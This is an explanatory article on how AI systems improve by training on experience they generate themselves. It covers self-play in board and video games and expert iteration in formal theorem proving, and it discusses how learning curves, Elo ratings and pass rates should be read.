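# How AI systems improve when they train on experience they generate themselves

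## What is self-generated experience, and how is improvement from it measured?

Self-generated experience is training data that an AI system, or an earlier version of it, produces itself. It can include games the system has played, positions its search has explored, or solutions it has written. Most AI systems begin with material that people made, such as captioned photographs, records of expert games, or text from the web. A well-known example of learning from self-generated experience is AlphaZero, an algorithm that DeepMind published in 2017. It starts with random moves, plays against itself, and reaches superhuman play at chess and Go without training on human games. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now learn partly from their own worked answers to math and programming problems.

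People can write only so much text and play only so many games, but a machine can keep producing experience for as long as someone pays for the computing. The measured gain from this extra experience depends a good deal on which quantities one plots against each other.

### Generate, judge, select, retrain

All these systems repeat the same loop. The system generates attempts at a task, and something judges them. A selection rule determines which attempts, or which parts of them, go into the training data and with what weight. The system then retrains on that data and starts generating again, slightly improved if the round went well. A round is one full pass through this loop. In some systems, rounds are clearly separated and take days. In others, generation and retraining run at the same time, so the boundary between rounds is partly a convention.

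Retraining changes a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. According to *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026), present-day networks have between a million and a trillion weights. The function turns an input, such as a board position, into an output, such as a probability for each legal move. The standard training method, gradient descent, measures how far the output is from the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over many examples.

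Often there is no desired output to compare the system's output with. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a score for what it did, and the score may come late. A network that loses a board game, for example, receives the result but no indication of which of its thirty moves was bad. Training makes the choices that led to good scores more probable and the other choices less probable.

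A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to assign a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. To write, it picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Because the choice is random, asking the model to solve the same problem a hundred times produces many different solutions, some right and some wrong. The training loop depends on this variation, since there would be nothing to select if every attempt were the same.

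In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero networks on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The network proposes moves, and a tree search tries out continuations from the current position to find better ones. The network plays against itself with the help of this search, then trains on these games so that its own proposals move closer to the moves the search found. This method is called expert iteration, and the games are called self-play. Most of the selection happens move by move within the search, and the final result of each game provides an overall check.

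### Who does the judging

The systems differ most in what judges the model's output. A judge that works independently of the model is called a verifier. The rules of a game are a nearly ideal verifier because they determine the result of every finished game with very little computation, and the network cannot alter them.

A proof checker verifies correctness almost perfectly. It accepts a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, only if each step follows from the ones before, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant to ask. Test suites verify computer programs less reliably, since a faulty program can pass tests that miss the fault.

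When the correct answers are already known, the check is narrower still. The model writes solutions to a collection of problems, and the loop keeps those whose final line matches the known answer. The literature calls training on these solutions self-taught reasoning. The check also accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The collection is limited because someone had to find the answers first.

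Some loops have no verifier. In some of these, the model or a copy of it grades its own work, and it is likely to miss the same errors when grading that it failed to recognise when writing. In others, nothing grades the output, and each generation trains on whatever the previous one produced. This can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety from one generation to the next. Loops as different as these are unlikely to improve along the same curve, and much of the disagreement about self-improving systems comes from applying results from loops with one kind of grading to loops with another.

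### Three curves that look alike

A graph titled "performance against training" can show any of three things.

A run curve tracks one system's performance through one training run. In Jones's experiments, every run curve was shaped roughly like a flattened S. The network played at random at first, then improved quickly, then leveled off at a level that depended on its size.

A learning curve may instead show performance by round, but a round is not a fixed amount of data, compute or anything else. Suppose a system gains 100 rating points each time its total experience doubles. If every round adds the same amount of experience, the system gains 100 points between rounds 1 and 2, another 100 by round 4, and another 100 by round 8, so its progress appears to slow when plotted by round. If each round doubled the total instead, the same system's plot would be a straight line.

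The last possibility is the compute frontier, the best performance that any run reaches at each level of training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, including those that generate the experience. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved about 2,800 snapshots, and took the best performance at each level of compute. The frontier passes from small networks, which learn fast and stop improving early, to large ones, which start slowly and end higher, so it can keep rising at a steady rate even though each run levels off.

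Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same gap between run and frontier in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Each network reached the frontier at one point in training and kept improving substantially afterward, but by then a larger network would have used the same compute better. Getting the most out of a fixed budget therefore means stopping a run long before it levels off. Anyone who looks only at finished runs will see plateaus everywhere. In Neumann and Gros's set-up, nearly all the compute went into generating games, which took roughly 2,000 passes through the network for each pass spent on learning from the results, and they left learning out of the count.

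Novikov complains of a similar confusion in machine learning generally, where "learning curve" can mean error plotted against the number of examples, the number of optimisation steps on a fixed set of examples, or resources. His categories differ from those above, but his rule also applies here: calling a curve exponential or a power law means nothing until the quantity on the horizontal axis is specified.

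### Ratings and pass rates

The vertical axis needs the same care. A game player has no score of its own, only results against opponents, and the usual way of turning results into a number is the Elo rating, which tournament chess made familiar. Behind it stands a simple model. Each player has a playing strength, a positive number, and when A meets B

win probability of A = strength A / (strength A + strength B),

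with a draw counting as half a win. The rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale:

rating = 400 × log10(strength).

If A is rated 400 points above B, the logarithms of their strengths differ by 1, so A is ten times as strong. The odds are then 10 to 1, and A should score 10/11, or about 91%. A lead of 800 points makes the odds 100 to 1. Because only ratios of strengths matter, multiplying every strength by the same number adds the same amount to every rating without changing any prediction. A rating of 1,500 therefore means nothing unless one knows the pool it came from. Jones avoided this problem for Hex by setting the rating of perfect play to zero, using a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

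Neumann and Gros point out that, because the rating is logarithmic, a steady rise in rating can understate the growth in strength. Suppose the rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute. Strength is then proportional to compute raised to the power c/400, even though the graph of the rating is a straight line that looks like modest, additive progress. If c is 400, the power is 1, so doubling the compute doubles the strength, and the player trained with twice the compute wins two games out of three. This power is called the scaling exponent, and much of the evidence on games concerns its size.

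Elo can be especially misleading in self-play because it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which this assumption fails and the ratings carry no information. A player that went from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock would beat its previous version every time without improving.

For language models, the usual measure is the pass rate, the share of problems, or of attempts at them, that a model gets right. Elo has no maximum, although a game can limit how high a player's rating goes. The best Connect Four networks of Neumann and Gros came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, which left them almost no room to improve. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten as it gets close, whatever is happening to the underlying skill. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points, but it cuts failures to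 a tenth. Novikov notes that scoring each answer as right or wrong against a fixed threshold also turns a smooth exponential curve into an S-shaped one, even though the learner has done nothing different. A plateau in a pass rate may therefore be a real ceiling, a level that further training approaches but does not pass, or it may only reflect the test's maximum score.

A pass rate also doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across problems. A model that gets 10% of its attempts right over 100 problems might solve ten of them every time and the other ninety never, or it might solve each one a tenth of the time. In the second case, ten independent attempts at each problem would solve about 65 of the 100. Coverage, written Pass@N, distinguishes these cases by measuring the share of problems that the model solves at least once in N attempts. This matters a great deal when a model learns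 from its own successes, because a problem it never solves gives it nothing to train on.

### Wright's law

The natural yardstick for all this is older than computing. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, with graphs of cost against the number of aeroplanes built. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, describes them: curves that fall steeply and then ever more gently, and that become straight lines once both axes are logarithmic. In symbols,

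cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(−w),

where the exponent w says how fast the cost falls. Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^(−w), which engineers call the progress ratio.

Aircraft assembly typically followed an 80% curve, according to *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964), so the fourth plane took 80% of the labour of the second, and the hundredth 80% of the labour of the fiftieth. That makes w about 0.32. If the labour for the first plane is set at 100, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.2. Each doubling of total output cuts the labour per plane by a fifth, but the amount saved shrinks from 20 to 16 to 12.8, and each doubling requires as many new planes as the factory has already built. To bring the labour down to 10, the factory would have to build nearly 1,300 planes. On ordinary axes the curve seems to level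 off almost from the start, though the labour per plane keeps falling towards zero.

Sources disagree about what Wright measured. Mishina reads him as describing the cost of the Nth plane, while *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* reads him as describing the average cost of all the planes up to that point. The difference matters little here, because after the first few planes, cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative output on either reading. Wright also did not claim to have found a law of learning. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, observes that he took care not to call his curve a learning curve. The causes Wright listed included workers' practice, but also cheaper labour and longer runs over which to spread the cost of setting up machines.

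Wright's law also holds fairly well outside aviation. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws on cost and production records for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted each law to the data up to some past date, then used it to forecast what came next. Wright's law forecast best. The generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output, came close behind, because output in most of these industries had grown exponentially, and the two laws then make nearly the same predictions. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found a similar result for 51 products and technologies and added a way to calculate the expected size of the forecast errors.

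Some industrial learning curves flatten, and a few turn upward. At Boeing's Seattle plant, labour per B-17 bomber fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, then rose above 21,000 by that December as the plant wound down production. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) cites nuclear reactors as a technology whose costs have risen with experience.

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant factor with each doubling, while under the power law for playing strength, strength rises by a constant factor. Both appear as straight lines on logarithmic axes. A pass rate cannot follow a power law for long because it cannot exceed 100%, but a failure rate can because it can keep shrinking towards zero. The main alternative is an exponential approach to a limit, in which each further trial, rather than each doubling, removes the same share of the remaining gap.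 The two shapes are hard to tell apart over a short stretch. Novikov's comparison shows that they separate only over long training and a wide range of measurement, which many AI experiments lack. Which of the curves for systems learning from their own experience resemble Wright's law, under different judges and when measured by run, by round or along the frontier?

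## How can a system improve by training on its own output?

A system can improve by training on its own output only if something makes that output better before retraining. A network that trains on its own moves exactly as it made them learns nothing on average, because gradient descent pulls its outputs towards what they already are. In board games, a search through possible continuations improves the output. Formal mathematics uses a similar search, and a proof checker accepts or rejects what the search finds. Neither method needs human examples to copy, but both take a lot of computation.

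### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, gave the method its name. They call the fast network the apprentice and the slow search the expert, so no human expert takes part. Their search is Monte Carlo tree search, which runs thousands of simulated games from the current position. At each position already in its tree, a simulation picks the move with the highest score:

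score = average result so far + c × √(log(visits to the position) / visits to the move).

The average favours moves that have done well, while the square root, weighted by the constant c, favours moves that the search has hardly tried. Once a simulation leaves the tree, the program finishes the game with random moves and credits the result to every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

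The network affects the score through one more term, w × (network's probability for the move) / (visits + 1). Anthony and colleagues set w to 100, so a move to which the network gives probability 0.3 starts with a bonus of 30, far above any possible average result. After 2,999 visits the bonus has shrunk to 0.01. The network therefore guides the search at first, but after many visits the simulated results determine which move scores highest.

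In each round, the current network plays against itself to produce positions. The search then explores each position, and the share of its visits that went to each move becomes the training target. A new network learns to predict those shares from the position alone. It then replaces the old network inside the search, which now simulates better candidate moves and so finds better moves than before.

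According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how much better the search plays than the network that guides it, and on how much of that gap the next network closes by imitating the search. The size of the gap limits how much the next network can improve in that round.

An experiment on 9×9 Hex compared two training targets. A search with no network, running 10,000 simulations per move, generated 100,000 moves. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, and another learned the share of simulations the search spent on each move. They were almost equally bad at predicting the chosen move, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Its target penalises confusing two nearly equal moves much less than missing a decisive one. Training on three more batches of 100,000 moves added another 120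 points. The network, which does no lookahead, then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from.

With this network added, the search won 97% of its games against the plain search, a lead of roughly 600 Elo points. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original, or about 40 points. The network made the search about twice as slow, but this slowdown is minor compared with the gain in strength.

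Anthony and colleagues then compared the full loop with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method without search. Both started from the same network. Over five training runs, expert iteration learned faster and reached stronger play, with little variation between runs. The researchers attribute this to the search, which considers several replies to each move, so its plans aren't tailored to one opponent.

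Retraining more often also helped. The system did substantially better when it retrained after every 24,300 moves, using the most recent 243,000, than when it trained in three rounds of 243,000 moves each. With frequent retraining, the search uses each improvement sooner, so more of the data comes from strong play. A version that kept all its old data seemed slightly better still.

In a longer run, the network learned to estimate who was winning as well as which move to play, and the system generated about 7.4 million more moves. Later networks, playing without search, comfortably beat earlier versions that used full search. The final player beat MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion with a hand-built theorem prover for Hex, in 75.3% of games at equal simulation counts, and in 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. A newer MoHex, about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board,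 was not available for a match. The experiment shows that the loop works, but the learning curves were still rising when training ended, so it doesn't show where improvement would have stopped.

### The AlphaZero version

DeepMind independently developed the same idea for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, and then generalised it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a position s and returns a vector p, with a probability for each legal move, and a number v, its estimate of the final result. The search uses p to choose which moves to examine and v to judge the positions it reaches, instead of playing random games from them.

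Both players choose their moves by search until the game ends. The rules then supply the label z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, seen from the side whose turn it was. Each position in the game thus comes with π, the visit shares from its search, and z. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the moves a.

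Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the search gives them 10%, 20% and 70% of its visits. The middle term is then about 1.90. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares, so training shifts probability towards the third move. If the network estimated v = 0.4 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, and training lowers the estimate for similar positions. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

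Of the two labels, the visit shares depend more on the network, because they come from a search that relies on its estimates. If the network overrated some kind of position, the search would steer towards it, and the next network would learn to do the same. The rules determine the game result, so such an error would eventually show up there as lost games.

AlphaZero doesn't train in distinct rounds. It keeps updating one network while that network generates the games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, tested each new network against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test, which Anthony and colleagues had also found unnecessary for Hex. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 of its TPUs, which are specialised AI chips, to play the games and only 64 newer ones to train the network.

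### Where the new information comes from, and when it runs out

The rules of Hex determine which player wins from every position under perfect play, so a loop of search and training adds no information that the rules don't contain. But a network's initial random weights encode none of this information, and extracting it takes computation. Each search works out a little about one position. Training stores the result in the weights in a form that carries over to similar positions, so the next search can build on it instead of repeating the work.

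The loop stalls when either half stops contributing. The search may stop finding better moves than the network does, because the line of play that would refute the move the network rates highest lies deeper than the simulations reach. The visit shares then roughly match the network's own probabilities, so training the network to imitate them changes little. More simulations can restart progress, but every game then takes more computation.

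The network may also be unable to reproduce what the search finds, which would fit the early plateaus of Jones's small networks. This shortfall can sometimes be overcome. Anthony and colleagues describe earlier work in which an Atari-playing network trained on 800,000 search moves still played far worse than the search. Their own network, trained with a different target and better-chosen positions, matched the search it learned from on Hex.

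Finally, play may already be nearly perfect, as it was for the best Connect Four networks of Neumann and Gros. These cases all look like the same plateau on a graph. A match between the network alone and the search it guides can help tell them apart. If the search wins easily, the network is not learning the better moves that the search finds. If the two play equally well, either the search is too weak to improve on the network or there is little left to improve.

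### A toy model

The same loop can run without a tree. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem with probability 0.1. It makes three attempts, and a verifier keeps a correct one if there is any. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 0.271.

Now suppose retraining on the kept solutions raises the model's success rate on a single attempt to this value, 0.271. The next round gives 1 − 0.729³ = 0.613, and the one after that gives 0.942. The success rate therefore follows an S-shaped curve, going from 0.10 to 0.27, 0.61 and 0.94. Three attempts nearly triple the rate while it is small, but the gains shrink near the top because few failures are left to remove.

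Each round cubes the failure rate, from 0.9 to 0.729 to 0.387 to 0.058. This is much faster than a constant percentage fall per round, let alone per doubling of experience. A harder problem follows the same pattern but needs more rounds before the gains become large. Starting from a success rate of 0.001, the model reaches only 0.027 after three rounds, but 0.52 after six and 0.89 after seven. Someone who saw only the first three rounds would probably conclude that the method had failed.

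This result depends on several optimistic assumptions. The most optimistic is that retraining raises the model to the full success rate that selection achieved. If the model closes only half the gap between its own rate and that one in each round, the sequence becomes 0.10, 0.19, 0.32, 0.51, 0.69, and the S-shaped curve rises more slowly. The example also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from two more tries.

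The smooth numbers are also averages. With a single problem, the first round has a 73% chance of producing no correct solution, and so no training data. The sequence applies only to a large group of similar problems in which success on some helps with the rest. If the model learns only the answers to the problems it trained on, its success rate on new ones may not improve at all.

The verifier in the example never makes mistakes. If instead 10% of attempts were correct and another 10% were wrong in a way the verifier missed, half of the kept solutions would be faulty, and retraining would make the faults more common along with the correct answers. This is one reason to study the loop in formal mathematics, where the checker almost never accepts a bad proof.

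### Theorem proving by rounds

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is a series of instructions called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of goals still to prove, and Lean checks the result. This resembles a game, but *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) identifies two differences. First, there is no fixed list of legal moves, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. Second, there is no opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so the difficulty rises automatically, but a theorem that is too hard for a prover stays too hard until the prover improves by some other means.

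Polu and colleagues used a language model to write tactics, which dealt with the missing list of moves. In place of the missing opponent, they supplied many statements of varied difficulty without their proofs. The model had 774 million weights and had trained on web text, mathematical text and human proofs from mathlib, Lean's main library. In each round, the current model searched once for a proof of each of about 25,000 mathlib statements. A second output estimated how long the remaining proof would be, and this estimate guided the search. They then pooled the successful searches from all rounds so far, removed duplicates, started again from the original base model, and trained it on this pool and the human proofs. Goals that a successful search had visited but left unproved served as negative examples for the length estimate.

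After eight rounds, the model proved 62.6% of unseen mathlib statements in a single attempt, up from 56.3%. Its average proof of training-set statements shrank from 4.8 tactics to 4.0, and by the end more than 90% of its training data was self-generated. Polu and colleagues plotted the pass rate against each model's place in the sequence, on a logarithmic axis, and found roughly a straight line. Every round used the same compute, so a model's place in the sequence is a proxy for cumulative compute. Going from the first model to the ninth is just over three doublings, so each doubling added about two percentage points to the pass rate and removed about 5% of the remaining failures.

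The pass rate rose much more slowly than the toy model would suggest. In that model, a problem with a tenth of the starting success rate needs only about two more rounds to reach the same level, so if the statements' difficulties were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the pass rate would rise by a similar amount every round. Instead, it rose by a similar amount each time the number of rounds doubled. Imperfect retraining could explain this, as could a growing pool of proofs to which each round adds a smaller share. Eight rounds are too few to tell whether this pattern would have continued.

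Extra compute alone might have produced the gain, so Polu and colleagues ran a control that kept sampling proofs from the first model without retraining it. They adjusted the control for the compute that expert iteration had used for training. The number of statements proved at least once still rose faster with expert iteration.

A second experiment tested whether the loop could progress from easy problems to hard ones. It used 5,600 synthetic inequalities in seven levels of difficulty, and the model received proofs for only 100 other, easy ones. Sampling without retraining proved none of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, while expert iteration proved six. That is a small number, but the model had seen no human proof at that level, so it must have reached those six by training on its own earlier proofs.

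For miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, researchers wrote 327 further statements by hand in Lean, mostly from textbooks for young contestants. The model eventually proved 100 of them. With this curriculum, the share of problems it proved in the benchmark's validation half, given 64 attempts at each, rose from 41.2% to 47.3%. Expert iteration on mathlib alone reached 44.1%. The curriculum run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one A100 graphics processor. The researchers thought the main remaining weakness was that the model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial reasoning steps.

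### AlphaProof and the provers since

To give AlphaProof more statements to train on, Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Many of the translations were wrong, but this did less harm than one might expect, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

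The system gives each statement a weight that sets how often the prover tries it. After eight attempts, a statement that the prover solves only some of the time keeps its full weight, while one it has never solved drops to a tenth of full weight. A statement it has proved 12 times in a row drops to a thousandth of full weight. The search budget for a statement also grows as the prover fails on it, from 250 simulations to at most 16,000. These adjustments keep training near the limit of what the prover can do, as the opponent does in a game.

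Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the roughly 80,000 used by the training loop. Hubert and colleagues show that, during the run, the share of statements with neither a proof nor a disproof fell steadily while the solve rate on unseen problems kept rising. The network also came to need far less search. At the end of training, it solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more simulations. This is the clearest direct evidence that training stores the results of search in the weights.

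The finished system also improves with more compute per problem. On hard problems, it runs the whole training loop again. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, and the prover trains on them until it solves the target or runs out of compute. The table shows solve rates on miniF2F, 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

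| Compute per problem | Method | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | search only | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | search only | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Compute rises 360,000-fold from the top row to the bottom. With each tenfold increase, the IMO rate rises steadily by about 4 to 5 points, and the Putnam rate rises less evenly, by about 5 points on average. The MiniF2F rate barely changes because the system was near the maximum score before the extra compute began.

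The gains also vary by subject. Hubert and colleagues report a rise from 38.6% to 75.7% on IMO number theory problems between the smallest budget and the largest, but only from 11.2% to 20.3% on combinatorics. Their translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where it correctly translated a third of sampled problems on its first try, compared with 81% in algebra. Poorer practice material may therefore partly explain the smaller gain. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of training on variants of each. Both problems it missed were combinatorics. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

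Later provers have overtaken these results. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) lists Goedel-Prover-V2 at 88.1% on miniF2F in 32 attempts and Seed-Prover at 99.6%. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12, and Aristotle performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. PutnamBench, the full collection from which AlphaProof's Putnam test came, has 672 problems in Lean, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several systems whose developers reported solving all of them in August and September 2026. Because the best scores are now at or near the maximum, these benchmarks can no longer show whether progress is slowing.

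The newer results are also less informative about learning from self-generated experience. The strongest provers with public weights are large language models that were trained on enormous amounts of human text before they wrote any proofs. Kripner and Straka point out that the published compute budgets for BFS-Prover-V2 and several similar systems leave out this earlier training, and that the developers have not released their training data. This makes it hard to separate the loop's contribution from that of the earlier training.

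NanoProof is an attempt to run the loop with little enough compute that it can be studied in the open. It follows AlphaProof's design with a small network, and it prunes unnecessary steps from the proofs it finds before training on them. In one run, this shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F in 16 attempts with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. AlphaProof solved 96.3%, but some 45 points is a small gain for tens of thousands of times the compute, even allowing for the different search budgets at test time. Kripner and Straka still consider it an open question whether small provers with search can match large language models at equal compute.

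## How fast did game-playing systems improve through self-play?

Because games take little compute to play and judge, researchers have tracked several systems from random play to strength beyond the best humans. In most training runs, ratings rose steeply at first and then more slowly for a long time. This pattern is partly due to the rating scale and partly due to the developers' choices of network size and training schedule.

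### Backgammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a small neural network that learned backgammon by playing both sides. For each roll of the dice, it scored every legal move and played the one with the highest score. Training then shifted its estimates of the result from earlier positions towards its estimate from the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result.

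At first the network moved at random, and games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed checkers, protect its own and build blocking points, but it needed tens of thousands to learn subtler ideas. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 units in its middle layer and no built-in knowledge of good play had reached a strong intermediate level, matching Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games.

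Tesauro found that the network improved quickly at first because its early lessons were linear, meaning that each feature of the board has a fixed value whatever else is on it. An exposed checker is bad, for instance. A player that knows only such rules already beats typical human beginners, and the network learned them in the first few percent of the run. During the rest of the run, it learned judgments that depend on context. For example, a point that blocks the opponent early in the game becomes a liability once all of one's own checkers have passed it.

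Later versions of TD-Gammon also received Neurogammon's hand-made features. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading human players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, with much more training and a search two moves deep, lost 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. The program stopped improving after about 1.5 million games of self-play. Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, and the search had changed along with the training, so these results do not show how much the extra self-play helped.

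### Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, learned from human games before it played itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while its predecessor had played 30 million over several months. The magazine's comparison of AlphaGo Zero's 4 processing units with its predecessor's 48 does not measure training hardware, because Silver and colleagues list four TPUs as the machine on which AlphaGo Zero played its matches.

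*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's paper, reports that in a game from 19 hours into the three-day run, the program already showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones live or die. A longer run lasted 40 days and, according to *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, about 30 million games. The program finished that run with an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Google DeepMind (2017) rated AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one Ke Jie, at about 4,800. With a lead of about 385 points, the program would be expected to beat Master in about nine games out of ten.

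Silver and colleagues then trained AlphaZero separately on three games, for 700,000 training steps each. The final matches had 100 games each, at one minute per move.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Overtook | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
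| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's short training times are a little misleading, because the 5,000 TPUs that played the games did about 5 TPU-years of work in the 9-hour chess run and about 19 in the Go run. AlphaZero overtook Elmo in shogi after 16% of its training steps, AlphaGo Lee in Go after 24% and Stockfish in chess after 43%. These percentages depend on how strong each rival was, so they are not evidence that AlphaZero learned shogi faster than chess. Its final scores correspond to leads of about 100 Elo points in chess, 400 in shogi and 70 in Go. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws between strong chess players compress the Elo scale, which makes the lead in chess look smaller.

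### Two video games

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player sees only part of the map, and a game takes about 45 minutes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the Dota 2 system OpenAI Five for 180 days spread over ten months. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. At its peak, training used 1,536 graphics processors (GPUs) to update the network, which had about 159 million weights. The network learned by reinforcement learning without tree search, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

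In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won.

The team tracked progress with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, by playing the network against a fixed pool of reference agents. A random player rates 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. The rating rose rapidly to 200 early in training, a gap of about 24 such leads. Berner and colleagues suspect that much of this speed comes from the scale, because learning to beat bad players consistently is easy.

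Smaller experiments show roughly how early the rating rose. Runs lasting about a week, at an eighth of the scale of a later full run called Rerun, could reach a rating of 175. They used between 1% and 2% of the compute that Rerun used to go well beyond the level that had beaten the champions.

The experiments also suggest why these systems use so much experience. Training on each piece of play two or three times, instead of once, could halve the speed of learning, and training on it eight times could prevent the network from learning to play competently. Learning also slowed considerably when the data came from a version of the network about eight versions old, a lag of only minutes. More hardware sped up training, but with diminishing returns. With eight times as much data per update, the network reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times sooner, so the faster run used roughly three times the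 compute.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating human replays. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested it anonymously on the game's online ladder. Imitation alone gave it an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. Twelve agents then trained together for 44 days on 32 TPUs each, a total of about 46 TPU-years. After 27 days, the agents were in the top 0.5% of players. After 44 days, they were in the top 0.15% on average, with ratings from 5,835 to 6,275 depending on which of the game's three races they played.

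Self-play added about 2,350 rating points, but it depended on training data from human games. In a shortened version of the experiment, the full method reached an Elo rating of 1,540, on a scale where a program that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" opponent has 603. An agent trained without human data reached only 149. Random play almost never produces the precise sequence of thousands of decisions needed to build air units, for instance, and a half-learned attempt loses more games than not trying. Penalties for straying too far from human play kept agents using such strategies until they had learned to win with them.

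### KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program, has the most detailed published learning curve of these systems. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it for 19 days on at most 28 V100 GPUs, starting from random play. Training began with a small network and switched to a larger one each time the larger one had caught up on the same data. The table gives the strongest network of each size. On the rating scale, ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, is at about zero.

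| Network size | Days so far | Games so far | Elo | Wu's rough description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks | 0.75 | 0.4 million | −1,276 | strong or top amateur |
| 10 blocks | 1.75 | 1.0 million | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 blocks | 7.5 | 2.5 million | −329 | superhuman |
| 20 blocks | 19 | 4.2 million | +76 | superhuman |

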